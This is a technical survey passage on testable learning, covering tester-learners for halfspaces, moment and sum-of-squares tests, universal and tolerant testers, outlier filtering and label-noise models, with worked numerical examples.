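They conjecture that any class with a tester-learner that uses queries and runs in time t also has one that runs without queries in time polynomial in t. Refutation cannot prove this, because refutation is sometimes much easier than testable learning. For monotone functions, refutation takes only 2^Õ(√d) time, while testable learning from samples takes 2^Ω(d).

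For this class, the list argument confirms the conjecture. If a random function labels the whole cube, queries return only random bits and give no information about which points are on the list, so a tester-learner with queries also needs time 2^Ω(d). The conjecture remains open for classes where the obstacle is computing time rather than the number of samples.

### Returning a member of the class

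Bun and colleagues showed that queries also allow testable learning to be proper, with about the same dependence on d. A learner is proper if its output belongs to the class, so a proper learner for halfspaces returns a halfspace. Polynomial regression is not proper, because it returns the sign of a polynomial, which may have millions of coefficients. A halfspace is easier to store and inspect because it has only d weights and a threshold.

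Their method for halfspaces first tests whether every halfspace has nearly the same error on the user's marginal as on the Gaussian. It then draws its own Gaussian points, queries their labels, and runs an existing proper learner on them. Finally, it checks that the resulting halfspace has nearly the same error on the user's data. If the two comparisons and the learner are each accurate to within ε, the output has error at most opt + 3ε on the user's data.

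Any tester-learner provides a test of fooling distance for halfspaces, but the first step requires more, because it concerns the sets where a halfspace disagrees with the labelling function, and these need not be halfspaces. Bun and colleagues solve this with two mixtures of the marginals. One takes its +1 points from the user's data and its −1 points from the Gaussian, and the other does the reverse. A halfspace's error is the sum of its mistakes on +1 points and its mistakes on −1 points, so if the total differs a lot between the two marginals, at least one of these parts does too. The mixture that takes the points with that label from the user's data matches the Gaussian on the other points. The halfspace therefore contains a noticeably different share of this mixture than of the Gaussian, which an ordinary test of fooling distance detects.

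For halfspaces, the running time is d^Õ(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶), where the second term comes from the proper learner they chose. Their theorem works with any proper learner for Gaussian data, so a faster one would reduce this term. For decision trees with s leaves under the uniform distribution, the running time is (d/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), close to the bound for improper tester-learners. This is consistent with Lange and Qiao's theorem, because queries change the form of the output without making the algorithm faster.

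Bun and colleagues obtain a proper tester-learner that uses no queries and has error 3·opt + ε. The algorithm first runs an ordinary tester-learner to get a hypothesis h, such as the sign of a polynomial, with error at most opt + ε. It can evaluate h at any point, so it can run the query method with h in place of the true labels. The best halfspace has error opt and h has error at most opt + ε, so they disagree on at most a 2·opt + ε fraction of the data. The query method therefore finds a halfspace that disagrees with h on at most about a 2·opt + 2ε fraction. Adding the error of h gives 3·opt + 3ε, and using a smaller ε throughout gives the stated bound. If the best halfspace has an error of 2%, the output's error is at most 6% + ε.

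## Polynomial-time testers with a weaker error guarantee

For homogeneous halfspaces under the Gaussian, error opt + ε takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), with or without a test. In early 2023 two groups independently found tester-learners that run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε if the error may be O(opt) + ε, a constant multiple of opt plus ε. One of their papers, *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, notes that a constant factor is the best possible in polynomial time, given the hardness results for plain learning.

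Those results do not rule out the weaker guarantee, because they rely on labels that even the best halfspace predicts barely better than random guessing. In the striped construction based on LWE, opt is just below 1/2, so a bound of 3·opt + ε exceeds 1 and any rule satisfies it.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on opt and on the constant C that the O hides. This table shows C·opt + ε for ε = 0.1% and two illustrative values of C:

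| opt | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 15.1% | 50.1% |
| 20% | 60.1% | above 100% |

At opt = 0.1%, a factor of 10 still leaves an accurate classifier. To guarantee the same error bound of 1.1%, a learner with error opt + ε would need ε = 1%, which puts 1/ε² = 10,000 in the exponent of its running time. At opt = 5%, the factor of 10 makes the guarantee worthless, because it allows 50% error, which random guessing also achieves.

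A learner needs no distributional test when opt is extremely small. With d = 100 and ε = 1%, about d/ε = 10,000 examples are enough to learn a halfspace from clean labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If opt is one in a million, a sample of that size contains a wrong label only about 1% of the time, so linear programming usually finds a good halfspace under any marginal distribution. The new algorithms are useful when opt is between these extremes.

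### Descending to a candidate direction

The algorithm of Gollakota and colleagues (2023) searches for a unit vector w whose halfspace sign(w·x) has low error. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of mistakes directly, because most small changes to w leave that number the same. The algorithm therefore uses a smoothed loss with a width σ. The loss is 0 for points more than σ/2 from the boundary on the correct side, and 1 for points more than σ/2 from it on the wrong side. In between, the loss changes smoothly, with slope 1/σ near the boundary.

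Only points in the band |w·x| ≤ σ/2 affect the gradient, because the loss is flat everywhere else. Each point x in the band moves w towards x if its label is +1 and away from x if its label is −1, and descent stops when these contributions cancel. Because the loss is not convex, descent could in general stop at a bad w, but under the Gaussian it can stop only near the best vector w* or its negative.

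To see why, let θ be the angle between w and w*, and let v be the direction perpendicular to w that points towards w*. The boundary of w* crosses the band only where |v·x| is at most σ/(2 tan θ). Elsewhere in the band, w* labels each point with the sign of v·x, so all these points pull w towards v. With σ = 0.02 and θ = 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), this limit is about 0.05, and about 96% of the points in the band lie beyond it. Without label noise, the total pull for a small σ is close to 1/π, or 0.32, as long as θ is much larger than σ. A vector with a gradient near zero must therefore be within an angle of order σ of w* or −w*.

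A smaller σ gives a better angle, but label noise limits how small σ can be. Suppose opt = 1%, so an adversary may corrupt 1% of the labels. At σ = 0.02, the band contains only 0.8% of Gaussian points, and the adversary can flip every label in it and reverse the pull. At σ = 0.2, the band contains 8%, and flipping an eighth of its labels cannot cancel the pull. So σ must be at least a constant times opt, which makes the final error O(opt) rather than opt + ε. Massart noise flips each label with probability at most some constant less than 1/2, so it cannot corrupt an entire band. This allows a smaller σ, and the same paper reaches opt + ε in polynomial time.

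The algorithm does not know opt, so it tries a grid of values for σ. Each run of descent produces a list of candidate vectors. The algorithm keeps all of these vectors and their negatives, then outputs the one with the fewest mistakes.

### Testing inside the band

The argument about the pull assumed Gaussian data. For other data, the tester must check that enough points lie in the outer parts of the band and that not too many lie near the crossing. These regions are rectangles in the plane of w and w*, and their probabilities are of order σ.

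A polynomial-time moment test on the whole data set is too coarse for this. At a fixed degree, it guarantees such probabilities only to within a fixed error, say 0.1. The region where |w·x| ≤ 0.01 and |v·x| is between 1 and 2 has Gaussian probability 0.22%, but an error of 0.1 allows anything from 0 to about 10%, so the region might be empty. Bringing the error below σ would take moments of degree about 1/σ², and σ would again appear in the exponent of the running time.

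Gollakota and colleagues instead split the probability into two factors:

P(region) = P(band) · P(|v·x| is between 1 and 2, given that x is in the band).

The first factor is small, but the algorithm knows w, so it can estimate this factor accurately by counting the points in the band. The second factor depends on the unknown direction v, but it isn't small. Under the Gaussian it is 0.27, because v·x is independent of w·x. A moment test on the points inside the band guarantees that the second factor is within 0.1 of this value, so it lies between 0.17 and 0.37. If the band contains 0.8% of the data, the region contains between 0.14% and 0.30%. The additive error of 0.1 in the second factor therefore changes the estimate for the region by a factor of less than 2, which is accurate enough for the argument about the pull.

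The test covers every direction v perpendicular to w at once. It relies on the 2022 theorem that matching moments fool functions of a constant number of halfspaces, which applies because whether a point is in the region depends only on where v·x falls. The required accuracy is constant, so the degree of the moments is also constant and the running time is polynomial.

So for each candidate w, the tester checks the share of points in the band and the low-degree moments of those points. Before the descent, it also checks that the second moments of the whole data set are roughly Gaussian. Unlike the global moment test, this procedure depends on the labels, because they determine the candidates, which in turn determine the bands. The hospital with ten diagnoses would have to run it ten times, and its data might pass for some diagnoses and fail for others.

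### From a small angle to a small error

Under the Gaussian, two homogeneous halfspaces at an angle θ disagree on exactly a θ/π fraction of the points. For other data, the narrow wedges between their boundaries could contain many more points. A candidate close to w* in angle could then have a much higher error than w*, so the algorithm has to test separately whether the wedges contain too many points.

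The tester has w but not w*, so it divides space into strips of width θ parallel to the boundary of w. A point in strip i is at least iθ from that boundary, so w and w* can disagree on it only if |v·x| is at least iθ/tan θ, which is about i. If v·x has a second moment near 1 within the strip, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the share of the strip's points on which they disagree by about 1/i². The sum of 1/i² over all strips is finite, so if each strip contains O(θ) of the data, the total disagreement is also O(θ).

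The tester therefore rejects if any strip contains more than 2θ of the points, or if the second moments perpendicular to w in some strip differ from the Gaussian's by more than 0.1 in any direction. The strips extend to a distance of √(2 log(1/θ)), and the tester checks that at most 5θ of the points lie farther out. For θ = 0.01, there are about 600 strips. Adding up these limits bounds the disagreement by about 16θ, compared with an actual disagreement of 0.32θ under the Gaussian. For an angle of 0.01 radians, the bound is about 16%, although the disagreement on Gaussian data would be 0.3%. Much of the hidden constant comes from these worst-case allowances.

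The proof that Gaussian data pass relies on w·x being independent of the perpendicular directions. For other strongly log-concave target distributions, Gollakota and colleagues use a cruder check with a single central strip and the k-th moments of the data. It guarantees that the disagreement is at most of order √k · θ^(1 − 1/(k+1)), which for k = 2 is θ^(2/3). At θ = 0.001, this is 0.01 before constants. Letting k grow like log(1/opt) reduces the final error to Õ(opt) + ε, but the running time becomes quasi-polynomial, with a power of log d in the exponent. Later testers that accept whole families of distributions achieve O(opt) + ε for a subclass of log-concave distributions.

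### Improving the direction in rounds

The other 2023 algorithm, in *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, averages the vectors y·x instead of using gradient descent. The average points from the −1 examples towards the +1 examples. Under the Gaussian with clean labels, it equals 0.80·w*, so it has the same direction as w*. On data that pass a low-degree moment test, its direction is still close to that of w*.

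Label noise can shift the average by up to about 4√opt, so a single average cannot give error O(opt). At opt = 1%, the shift can be as large as about 0.4, half the length of the vector. The algorithm therefore uses the average only to get a rough direction, then improves that direction by localisation, which concentrates on the points near the current boundary.

Suppose the current vector w is within distance δ of w*. One round works as follows:

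1. Keep each point with probability exp(−(w·x)²(1/δ² − 1)/2), which favours points near the boundary. If the data are Gaussian, this keeps a δ share of them. Reject if the share is below δ/2 or above 3δ/2.
2. The kept Gaussian points again follow a Gaussian distribution, but it is narrower by a factor of δ in the direction w. Stretch that direction by 1/δ to restore the standard Gaussian.
3. Run the moment test on the stretched points, and average y·x to get a new rough direction.
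4. Undo the stretching.

Stretching magnifies the small difference between w and w* to an ordinary size, so a rough estimate of it is useful. Undoing the stretch then shrinks the remaining error to about δ times its size. The paper starts from a distance of 1/100 and proves that each round at least halves the distance, so seven rounds bring it below 0.0001.

This is called soft localisation because it thins out distant points gradually instead of cutting them off at the edge of a band. Gaussian data remain Gaussian after the thinning, so every round can use the same test and the same learner. Noise sets the same limit as before. If all the wrong labels are near the boundary, they remain after the thinning, and their share among the kept points can reach 2·opt/δ. Once δ is down to a constant multiple of opt, more rounds don't help. A strip test like the one above then certifies that the small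 distance implies a small disagreement.

The theorem is about growth rates, and its constants are far from practical. Even if all unspecified constants equal 1, the proof requires the rough learner to have an accuracy parameter of 1/20,000. The formula for the moment test then gives a degree of about 4 billion. This degree does not grow with d or 1/ε, so the running time is polynomial, but no computer could carry out the test. With the same constants, the guarantee is trivial unless opt is below 0.005%. The proof does not optimise these numbers, and a better analysis could reduce them a lot.

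### Halfspaces that miss the origin

Both algorithms assume that the hyperplane passes through the origin, but in many real rules it does not. If patients' measurements are Gaussian and 2% of patients have a disease, a halfspace that separates those patients from the rest must have a threshold of about 2.

In learning without a distributional assumption, one can add a constant coordinate to every point, which turns the threshold into an ordinary weight. Here, the added coordinate would make the marginal non-Gaussian. The average of y·x also carries less information as the threshold t grows. Its length under the Gaussian falls from 0.80 at t = 0 to 0.009 at t = 3, and the only known way to certify such a short vector is to match moments of a degree that grows like the inverse of its length. The band methods also fail, because they need a roughly correct starting direction.

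*Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time tester-learner for general halfspaces with an error bound that does not grow with the dimension. It achieves error Õ(√opt) + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The algorithm finds a point on or near the unknown hyperplane and moves the origin there, which makes the halfspace nearly homogeneous.

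To find such a point, the algorithm averages the points that carry the rarer label. With clean labels, these points all lie on the far side of the hyperplane from the origin, whatever the marginal, so their mean does too, and the segment from the origin to the mean must cross the hyperplane. The algorithm tries closely spaced points along this segment. It thins out and rescales the data around each one so that Gaussian data would become a standard Gaussian centred there, then runs the earlier tester-learner for homogeneous halfspaces. It outputs the resulting halfspace with the lowest measured error.

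The tester runs two checks. The first is that the second moments of the data are bounded, which ensures that wrong labels cannot move the mean far. The second is that the data projected onto the direction of the mean looks Gaussian, which ensures that the mean is not so far out that almost no points remain after the thinning.

The square root comes from the first of these tests. If a fraction B of the data has the rarer label, wrong labels can move the mean by up to √(2·opt)/B. This is small only if B is well above √opt. If B is smaller, the algorithm can give every point the more common label, which has an error of B. For example, if opt is 0.01%, √opt is 1%. If 10% of the labels are +1, wrong labels move the mean by at most 0.14. If only 0.5% are +1, always predicting −1 gives an error of 0.5%.

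This guarantee is much weaker than O(opt). The proof has an extra factor of log²(1/opt), so even if all other constants were 1, the bound would drop below 1/2 only when opt is below about 0.002%. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggested that certifying higher moments might improve the guarantee. They left open whether O(opt) + ε is possible and whether the method extends beyond the Gaussian. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies the same class under a restriction on the label noise, which raises the separate problem of testing that restriction.

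### Log-concave targets and several halfspaces

In autumn 2026, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma nearly closed both gaps with a different method in *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners*. Their polynomial-time tester-learner for general halfspaces achieves error Õ(opt) + ε for any fixed log-concave target distribution, meaning one whose density has a concave logarithm. Such distributions include the Gaussian, the uniform distribution on any bounded convex set, and the Laplace distribution, which the 2022 fooling argument could not handle.

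The method also covers multi-index models, another name for functions that vary in only a few directions. For any function of K halfspaces, it achieves error (1 + c)·opt + ε for any chosen c > 0. The polynomial-time and quasi-polynomial-time results now stand as follows, where polylog(1/ε) is a power of log(1/ε):

| Class | Target distribution | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Gaussian | O(opt) + ε | polynomial in d, 1/ε |
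| General halfspaces | Gaussian (2024) | Õ(√opt) + ε | polynomial in d, 1/ε |
| General halfspaces | Any fixed log-concave (2026) | Õ(opt) + ε | polynomial in d, 1/ε |
| General halfspaces | Any fixed log-concave (2026) | O(opt) + ε | polynomial in d, times 2^polylog(1/ε) |
| Functions of K halfspaces, K and c fixed | Any fixed log-concave (2026) | (1 + c)·opt + ε | polynomial in d, times 2^polylog(1/ε) |

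The new method relies on boosting, a standard technique that combines many weak rules, each slightly better than a coin flip, into an accurate one. After each rule, it gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong. If the weak learner, the algorithm that finds these rules, works whenever the noise is below 1/C, the final error is (C/2)·opt + ε. A weak learner that tolerates 5% noise gives 10·opt + ε, and one that tolerates 45% gives about 1.11·opt + ε. For functions of K halfspaces, low-degree sandwiching polynomials provide weak learners that tolerate noise close to 50%.

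The difficulty is that the reweighted data are no longer log-concave, even if the original data were. The algorithm therefore compares the low-degree moments of the reweighted data with those of the target. If they differ clearly in some direction, it splits the space with a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction and repeats the comparison in each part. If the data come from the target, this process ends with polynomially many convex regions, and the moments nearly match in regions that hold most of the weight. The weak learner then works in each of those regions.

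This procedure needs little change to become a tester. The algorithm draws its own sample from the known target distribution and compares the user's data with it, region by region. It rejects unless the cutting ends within fixed limits on time and samples and the moments match on most of the data. When both conditions hold, the weak learner succeeds whatever the marginal is, and boosting itself needs no distributional assumption.

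The two error bounds for general halfspaces reflect how hard it is to find a direction in which the moments differ. Finding one takes polynomial time for the first two moments, which are enough for error Õ(opt) + ε. Error O(opt) + ε requires the first four moments. Finding the worst direction for a fourth moment is believed to be hard in general, so the algorithm reduces the search to a low-dimensional subspace and searches it exhaustively. The exhaustive search accounts for the factor 2^polylog(1/ε).

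For several halfspaces, the running time is formally polynomial in d, but the exponent grows like exp((K²/c)⁴), ignoring constants. With K = 2 and c = 1, which gives error 2·opt + ε for an intersection of two halfspaces, the exponent is about e^256, or 10^111. The bounds for a single halfspace avoid this growth because they use at most four moments.

The tester also covers fewer distributions than the learner it is based on. The learner, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, works under every log-concave marginal, even an unknown one. To use the tester, the user has to name one log-concave distribution in advance and be able to draw samples from it. The tester may reject data from other log-concave distributions, even though the learner would have succeeded on them.

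## Accepting more than one exact distribution

Completeness, as Rubinfeld and Vasilyan defined it, protects data from rejection only if its marginal is exactly the target distribution. No real data set meets this condition, if only because computers store rounded numbers, so a tester could reject all real data and still satisfy the definition. Suppose a hospital records 100 Gaussian measurements per patient, rounded to two decimals. Rounding raises the average fourth power of each coordinate from 3 to about 3.00005. For d = 100 and k = 4, the moment test for halfspaces allows an error of about 10⁻⁹ in this moment, or 10⁻⁵ with the tighter calculation. The change from rounding exceeds both, so the test would reject with a sample as large as the theorem requires.

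Researchers have strengthened completeness in two ways. A universal tester must accept every distribution in a large family, and a tolerant tester must accept every distribution within a stated distance of one target.

### One tester for a whole family

*Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) gave the first universal tester-learner, which learns homogeneous halfspaces to error O(opt) + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The soundness guarantee is the same as before, but completeness now covers an infinite family of marginals.

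A tester cannot compare moments with fixed values, because members of the family have different moments. Among one-dimensional distributions with variance 1, the fourth moment is 1.8 for the uniform distribution on an interval, 3 for the Gaussian and 6 for the Laplace distribution. In principle, a tester could check whether the measured moments match those of some member of the family, but the authors consider this a very hard problem. Their tester only checks that certain moments are not too large or too small.

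The learner is the gradient descent from the previous section, which produces a candidate vector w. The proof needs a constant share of the points in the narrow band around w's boundary to have |v·x| above some constant, where v is an unknown direction perpendicular to w. Earlier testers established this by matching moments inside the band. The new one uses the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which holds for any non-negative quantity Z:

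P(Z > ½·average of Z) ≥ ¼·(average of Z)² / (average of Z²).

With Z = (v·x)², the right-hand side depends only on the second and fourth moments in direction v. If these are 1 and 3, as for the Gaussian, at least 1/12 of the points have |v·x| above 0.71. The true share for the Gaussian is 48%, so the bound is crude, but it holds for every distribution with the same two moments. If the fourth moment is 30, the guaranteed share is still 1/120. The proof relies on hypercontractivity, which means that high moments are at most a constant times the matching power of low ones.

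### Certifying every direction at once

The tester does not know v, so it has to bound the fourth moment in every direction. Finding the direction with the largest fourth moment is hard, but a sum-of-squares program can compute an upper bound that holds in every direction without finding the worst one.

Suppose each coordinate of x is an independent random sign. Expanding the fourth power gives

average of (v·x)⁴ = 3|v|⁴ − 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴).

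3|v|⁴ minus the fourth moment in direction v equals 2(v₁²)² + … + 2(v_d²)². This sum of squares cannot be negative, so the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction of length 1. For other data, the program searches for the smallest M for which M|v|⁴ minus the fourth moment is a sum of squares of polynomials in v. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when its coefficients fit into a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and semidefinite programming can search such matrices in polynomial time. For d = 100, the matrix has 5,050 rows, one for each product of two coordinates.

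For each candidate w, the tester runs four checks:

1. It rejects if the band contains too large a share of the points.
2. It computes the second moments of the band's points perpendicular to w, and rejects if any direction has too little spread. One eigenvalue calculation covers all directions.
3. It runs the sum-of-squares program on the same points, and rejects if the certified limit M is too high.
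4. It checks that a halfspace at a small angle to w disagrees with w on few points. Earlier testers examined each strip parallel to the boundary separately, while this one combines the strips into a single matrix.

The limit M is never below the true maximum, so acceptance guarantees the bound the proof needs. Completeness requires that M not be much higher than the true maximum on well-behaved data. Kothari and Steinhardt proved in 2017 that this holds for distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, given a sample of (2d·log(4d/δ))⁴ points, where δ is the failure probability. For d = 100 and δ = 1%, that is about 2 × 10¹³ points.

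### Which distributions pass

A distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant γ if the variance of every smooth function is at most γ times the average squared length of its gradient. The Gaussian has γ = 1. Distributions with separate clusters have a large γ. For example, suppose two equal clusters are 2 units apart and 0.1% of the points lie in the gap. A function that rises steadily across the gap, from 0 in one cluster to 1 in the other, has a variance of about 1/4. Its slope is 1/2 in the gap and 0 elsewhere, so its average squared slope is 0.00025. Therefore γ must be at least about 1,000.

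Each distribution in the family must also have variance between fixed limits in every direction. The density of every two-dimensional projection must be bounded, stay above some constant near the origin and fall off fast enough away from it. All log-concave distributions that are isotropic (mean 0, with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1) meet these extra conditions. Rescaling data to unit variance does not change the class of homogeneous halfspaces, but shifting the mean to 0 moves the hyperplane away from the origin.

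Strongly log-concave distributions have a bounded γ. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits (KLS) conjectured in 1995 that a single γ works for every isotropic log-concave distribution in every dimension. In other words, they conjectured that linear functions are the worst case for the Poincaré inequality, up to a constant factor.

The conjecture matters because the universal tester-learner's error bound is a constant times (1 + γ⁴)·opt, plus ε. In 2023, the best bound on γ was of order log d, which gives an error of order (log d)⁴·opt + ε. In July 2026, *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)* lowered the bound on γ to order √log d, which reduces the factor multiplying opt to order (log d)².

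Three groups proved the full conjecture in October 2026. *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (Song and Zhang, 2026) and *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) showed that some universal constant works. According to the second paper's acknowledgements, ChatGPT found most of its proofs and ideas. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proved that γ ≤ 25. The universal tester therefore accepts all isotropic log-concave distributions with error O(opt) + ε, and this result no longer depends on an unproved condition.

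The constant is still very large. With γ = 25, γ⁴ is 390,625, so even if all other factors were 1, the guarantee would be better than random guessing only for opt below about one in a million. At that noise level, linear programming usually works without any test. The proof uses γ⁴ only to bound the fourth moment, so data with a small certified fourth moment would get a much smaller factor.

The result for Massart noise never depended on the conjecture, because the learner can compensate for a large γ by narrowing the band, which increases the running time but not the error. The tester-learner accepts every isotropic log-concave marginal and reaches opt + ε in polynomial time, provided that the noise is Massart.

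### Deleting outliers before the test

A universal tester can still reject because of a few bad records. Suppose that in one record out of 10,000, a misplaced decimal point turns a Gaussian coordinate into 100. The total variation distance from the Gaussian is only 0.0001, but the average fourth power of that coordinate rises from 3 to about 10,000, so both the moment test and the sum-of-squares test would reject.

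Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) built the first tolerant tester-learners in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. These must accept any marginal within total variation distance θ of the target. They may also accept marginals that are farther away, so they do not need to measure the distance, which is impossible for the Gaussian.

Their method is spectral outlier removal. It compares the user's data with a fresh sample from the target:

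1. Consider all polynomials p of degree at most k for which p² averages at most 1 under the target. Delete every data point at which some such p² exceeds a very high limit, of order d^(3k)/ε.
2. Among these polynomials, find the one whose square has the largest average over the remaining data. This is an eigenvector calculation, which explains the word "spectral".
3. If that average is at most about 50, stop.
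4. Otherwise, find a cut-off τ such that the share of the data with p² > τ is at least ten times the share of the target with p² > τ. Delete those data points and return to step 2.

The cut-off in step 4 always exists. The average of p² equals the area under the curve that plots the share of points with p² > τ against τ. If the data's curve were everywhere less than ten times as high as the target's, the average over the data would be less than about 10, but step 4 runs only when that average is above 50.

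Suppose d = 100, k = 1, and 1% of the records have a first coordinate of 100, while all other values are Gaussian. The polynomial from step 2 is then almost exactly x₁, and its square averages about 101. The share of records with |x₁| > 3.26 is about ten times what it would be under the Gaussian, so the procedure deletes them. This removes all the bad records and about 0.1% of the good ones. The average of x₁² falls to about 1, and the procedure stops.

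Each deleted region's share of the data is at least ten times its share of the target distribution, so at least nine tenths of the deleted data is surplus. The deletion rule also has to work on new points, so it must not become too complicated. Goel and colleagues limit the number of rounds by showing that the sum of the average squares of all monomials shrinks by a fixed factor in each round.

After the deletions, for every polynomial p of degree at most k, the average of p² over the remaining data is at most 200 times its average under the target. This bound replaces the moment test. Let g be the gap between a pair of sandwiching polynomials. If g² averages at most ε²/200 under the target, it averages at most ε² over the remaining data, so g averages at most ε. Polynomial regression on those data then succeeds for the same reason as before. Using a closer pair of polynomials compensates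 for the factor of 200, which would be too large an error for a moment test.

### What tolerance costs

The tester estimates what share of the user's distribution the procedure deletes, and rejects if this exceeds 2θ by more than a small multiple of ε. If the marginal is within θ of the target, the procedure deletes at most about θ of the target and therefore at most about 2θ of the data, so the tester accepts. The learner's hypothesis may be wrong on every deleted point, so the error guarantee is opt + 2θ + ε. With θ = ε = 1%, this is opt + 3%. The proof also works with the measured share in place of 2θ, so if the procedure deletes 0.2% of the data, the guarantee is opt + 0.2% + ε.

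Some loss proportional to θ is unavoidable unless an efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces under every marginal. Suppose a tolerant tester-learner did achieve opt + ε. One could then take a hard learning problem with any marginal and add Gaussian points with coin-flip labels until the hard problem makes up a θ share of the mixture. The tester must accept this mixture. Every rule has error 1/2 on the Gaussian points, so all of the excess error ε comes from the θ share. The learner would thus solve the hard problem with excess error ε/θ, which is 10% for θ = 10% and ε = 1%, and so would achieve agnostic learning without a distributional assumption.

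Tolerance also increases the running time for halfspaces from d^Õ(1/ε²) to d^Õ(1/ε⁴), because the square of the gap has to be small. For decision trees with s leaves on the uniform cube, the running time remains d^O(log(s/ε)).

The procedure also accepts some distributions that are far from the target. If a clinic sees only patients whose first measurement is above average, the marginal is half of a Gaussian with its density doubled, at total variation distance 1/2 from the full Gaussian. The average of any p² at most doubles, so the procedure stops immediately and deletes almost nothing. Goel and colleagues note that a closely related tester accepts every distribution that makes no event more than twice as likely as it is under the target.

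### Learning from contaminated data without rejecting

A tolerant tester deletes suspicious points before deciding whether to reject. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) refined the deletion step and also used it in settings where the learner never rejects.

Their filter looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average on the data, rather than the average of its square, is too large. It therefore needs only sandwiching polynomials with a small average gap. It also compares whole polynomials with a sample from the target, so the size of their coefficients no longer matters. This gave the first tester-learners with near-optimal error for functions of halfspaces under any fixed log-concave distribution, including the Laplace distribution, and they are also tolerant. The lower-degree sandwiching polynomials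 that Klivans and colleagues constructed in 2026 make these tester-learners faster for several halfspaces under the Gaussian.

The filter gives two kinds of guarantee for contaminated training data. One is for bounded contamination, where an adversary replaces up to a share η of a clean sample with arbitrary labelled points. Assuming some function in the class labels all the clean points correctly, error is measured only on the clean distribution. The filter followed by polynomial regression achieves error 2η + ε, which is 10% + ε if 5% of the records are corrupt. In general, no algorithm can do better than 2η.

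Regression alone fails here because a single point far from the origin can make the loss of a good polynomial arbitrarily large. A polynomial p that approximates a function with values +1 and −1 has p² close to 1 on average. The filter also keeps the average of p² − 1 small over the remaining data. As a result, p can be large on only a few of the remaining outliers, and the others can increase the loss only by a limited amount.

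This argument requires only ordinary approximating polynomials, not sandwiching ones, so it covers convex sets under the Gaussian, in time d^Õ(√d/ε⁸). Every tester-learner for convex sets needs 2^Ω(d) samples, but that bound doesn't apply here because the contamination learner assumes that most of the data are Gaussian, while a tester-learner has to check its distributional assumption.

Under heavy contamination, the adversary may add far more points than the clean sample contains. If the full data set is at most Q times as large as its clean part, the learner's error on the clean distribution is at most Q·opt_total + ε, where opt_total is the lowest error of any function in the class on the full data set. Suppose 1,000 clean records are mixed with 1,000 arbitrary ones, so Q = 2, and the best halfspace makes 60 mistakes in total. Then opt_total is 3% and the bound is 6% + ε, where 6% is the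 error rate on the clean records if all 60 mistakes fall there. The learner cannot identify the clean records, and Klivans and colleagues prove that for any non-trivial class no algorithm can guarantee less than half of Q·opt_total.

To avoid losing clean points, the filter deletes a region only if it contains at least about 2Q/ε times as much data as expected under the target distribution. This factor is 40 for Q = 2 and ε = 0.1. This setting requires sandwiching polynomials. Learning intersections of k halfspaces takes time d^Õ(Q²k⁶/ε⁴). Monotone functions require exponentially many samples, as in testable learning.

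The authors describe heavy contamination as a search version of testable learning, because the algorithm looks for a well-structured part of the data instead of deciding whether all of it is well structured. But the user has to know a limit on Q and believe that a 1/Q share of the data came from the target. If that belief is false, the error bound refers to a clean distribution that does not exist.

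### How much real data this covers

For halfspaces, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Tester-learner | Must accept | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment test (2022) | Exactly the Gaussian | opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Universal (2023), homogeneous halfspaces only | Every isotropic log-concave distribution | O(opt) + ε | polynomial in d, 1/ε |
| Tolerant (2024) | Everything within θ of the Gaussian | opt + 2θ + ε | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |

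Log-concave distributions have a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. Measurements from two distinct groups of patients may have two peaks, incomes have heavier tails, and yes-or-no answers have no density. A universal tester may accept such data, but completeness does not require it to.

Tolerance handles a small share of bad records well, but it does not formally cover the rounded measurements from the start of this section. Rounded values lie on a grid, which a Gaussian sample lands on with probability 0, so their total variation distance from the Gaussian is 1. In practice they should still pass, because rounding to two decimals barely changes the average of a low-degree p², and the outlier procedure allows that average to differ by a factor of about 50.

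A tester that accepts everything close to any member of a broad family would combine the two properties. In 2024, Goel and colleagues left open the problem of building one when test data may differ from training data. The later testers for log-concave distributions, from 2025 and 2026, still work with one named target distribution at a time.

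## Testing assumptions about label noise

Most of the testers so far must accept data with the right marginal, whatever the labels are. This makes error opt + ε slow to reach, because even without a test, SQ algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε²) to learn halfspaces with arbitrary labels. Much faster learners also assume that the wrong labels follow some pattern, for instance that mistakes are equally likely everywhere. In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) asked whether an efficient tester can check that assumption too.

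Their definition changes only completeness. The tester must accept when the joint distribution of points and labels satisfies the assumptions, for example when the points are Gaussian and the labels come from a halfspace with a limited amount of noise. It may reject Gaussian points labeled in any other way. Soundness must still hold for any marginal and any labels.

The 2023 tester-learner for Massart noise by Gollakota and colleagues has a weaker form of soundness. It assumes the noise model and tests only the points, so acceptance guarantees nothing if the labels don't follow that model.

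### Three kinds of label noise

Suppose a halfspace determines the correct labels and noise then flips some of them.

- Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability η, independently of the point.
- Massart noise flips the label of point x with a probability η(x) that may vary from point to point but never exceeds a bound η.
- Adversarial noise can flip any labels at all, which is the setting of agnostic learning.

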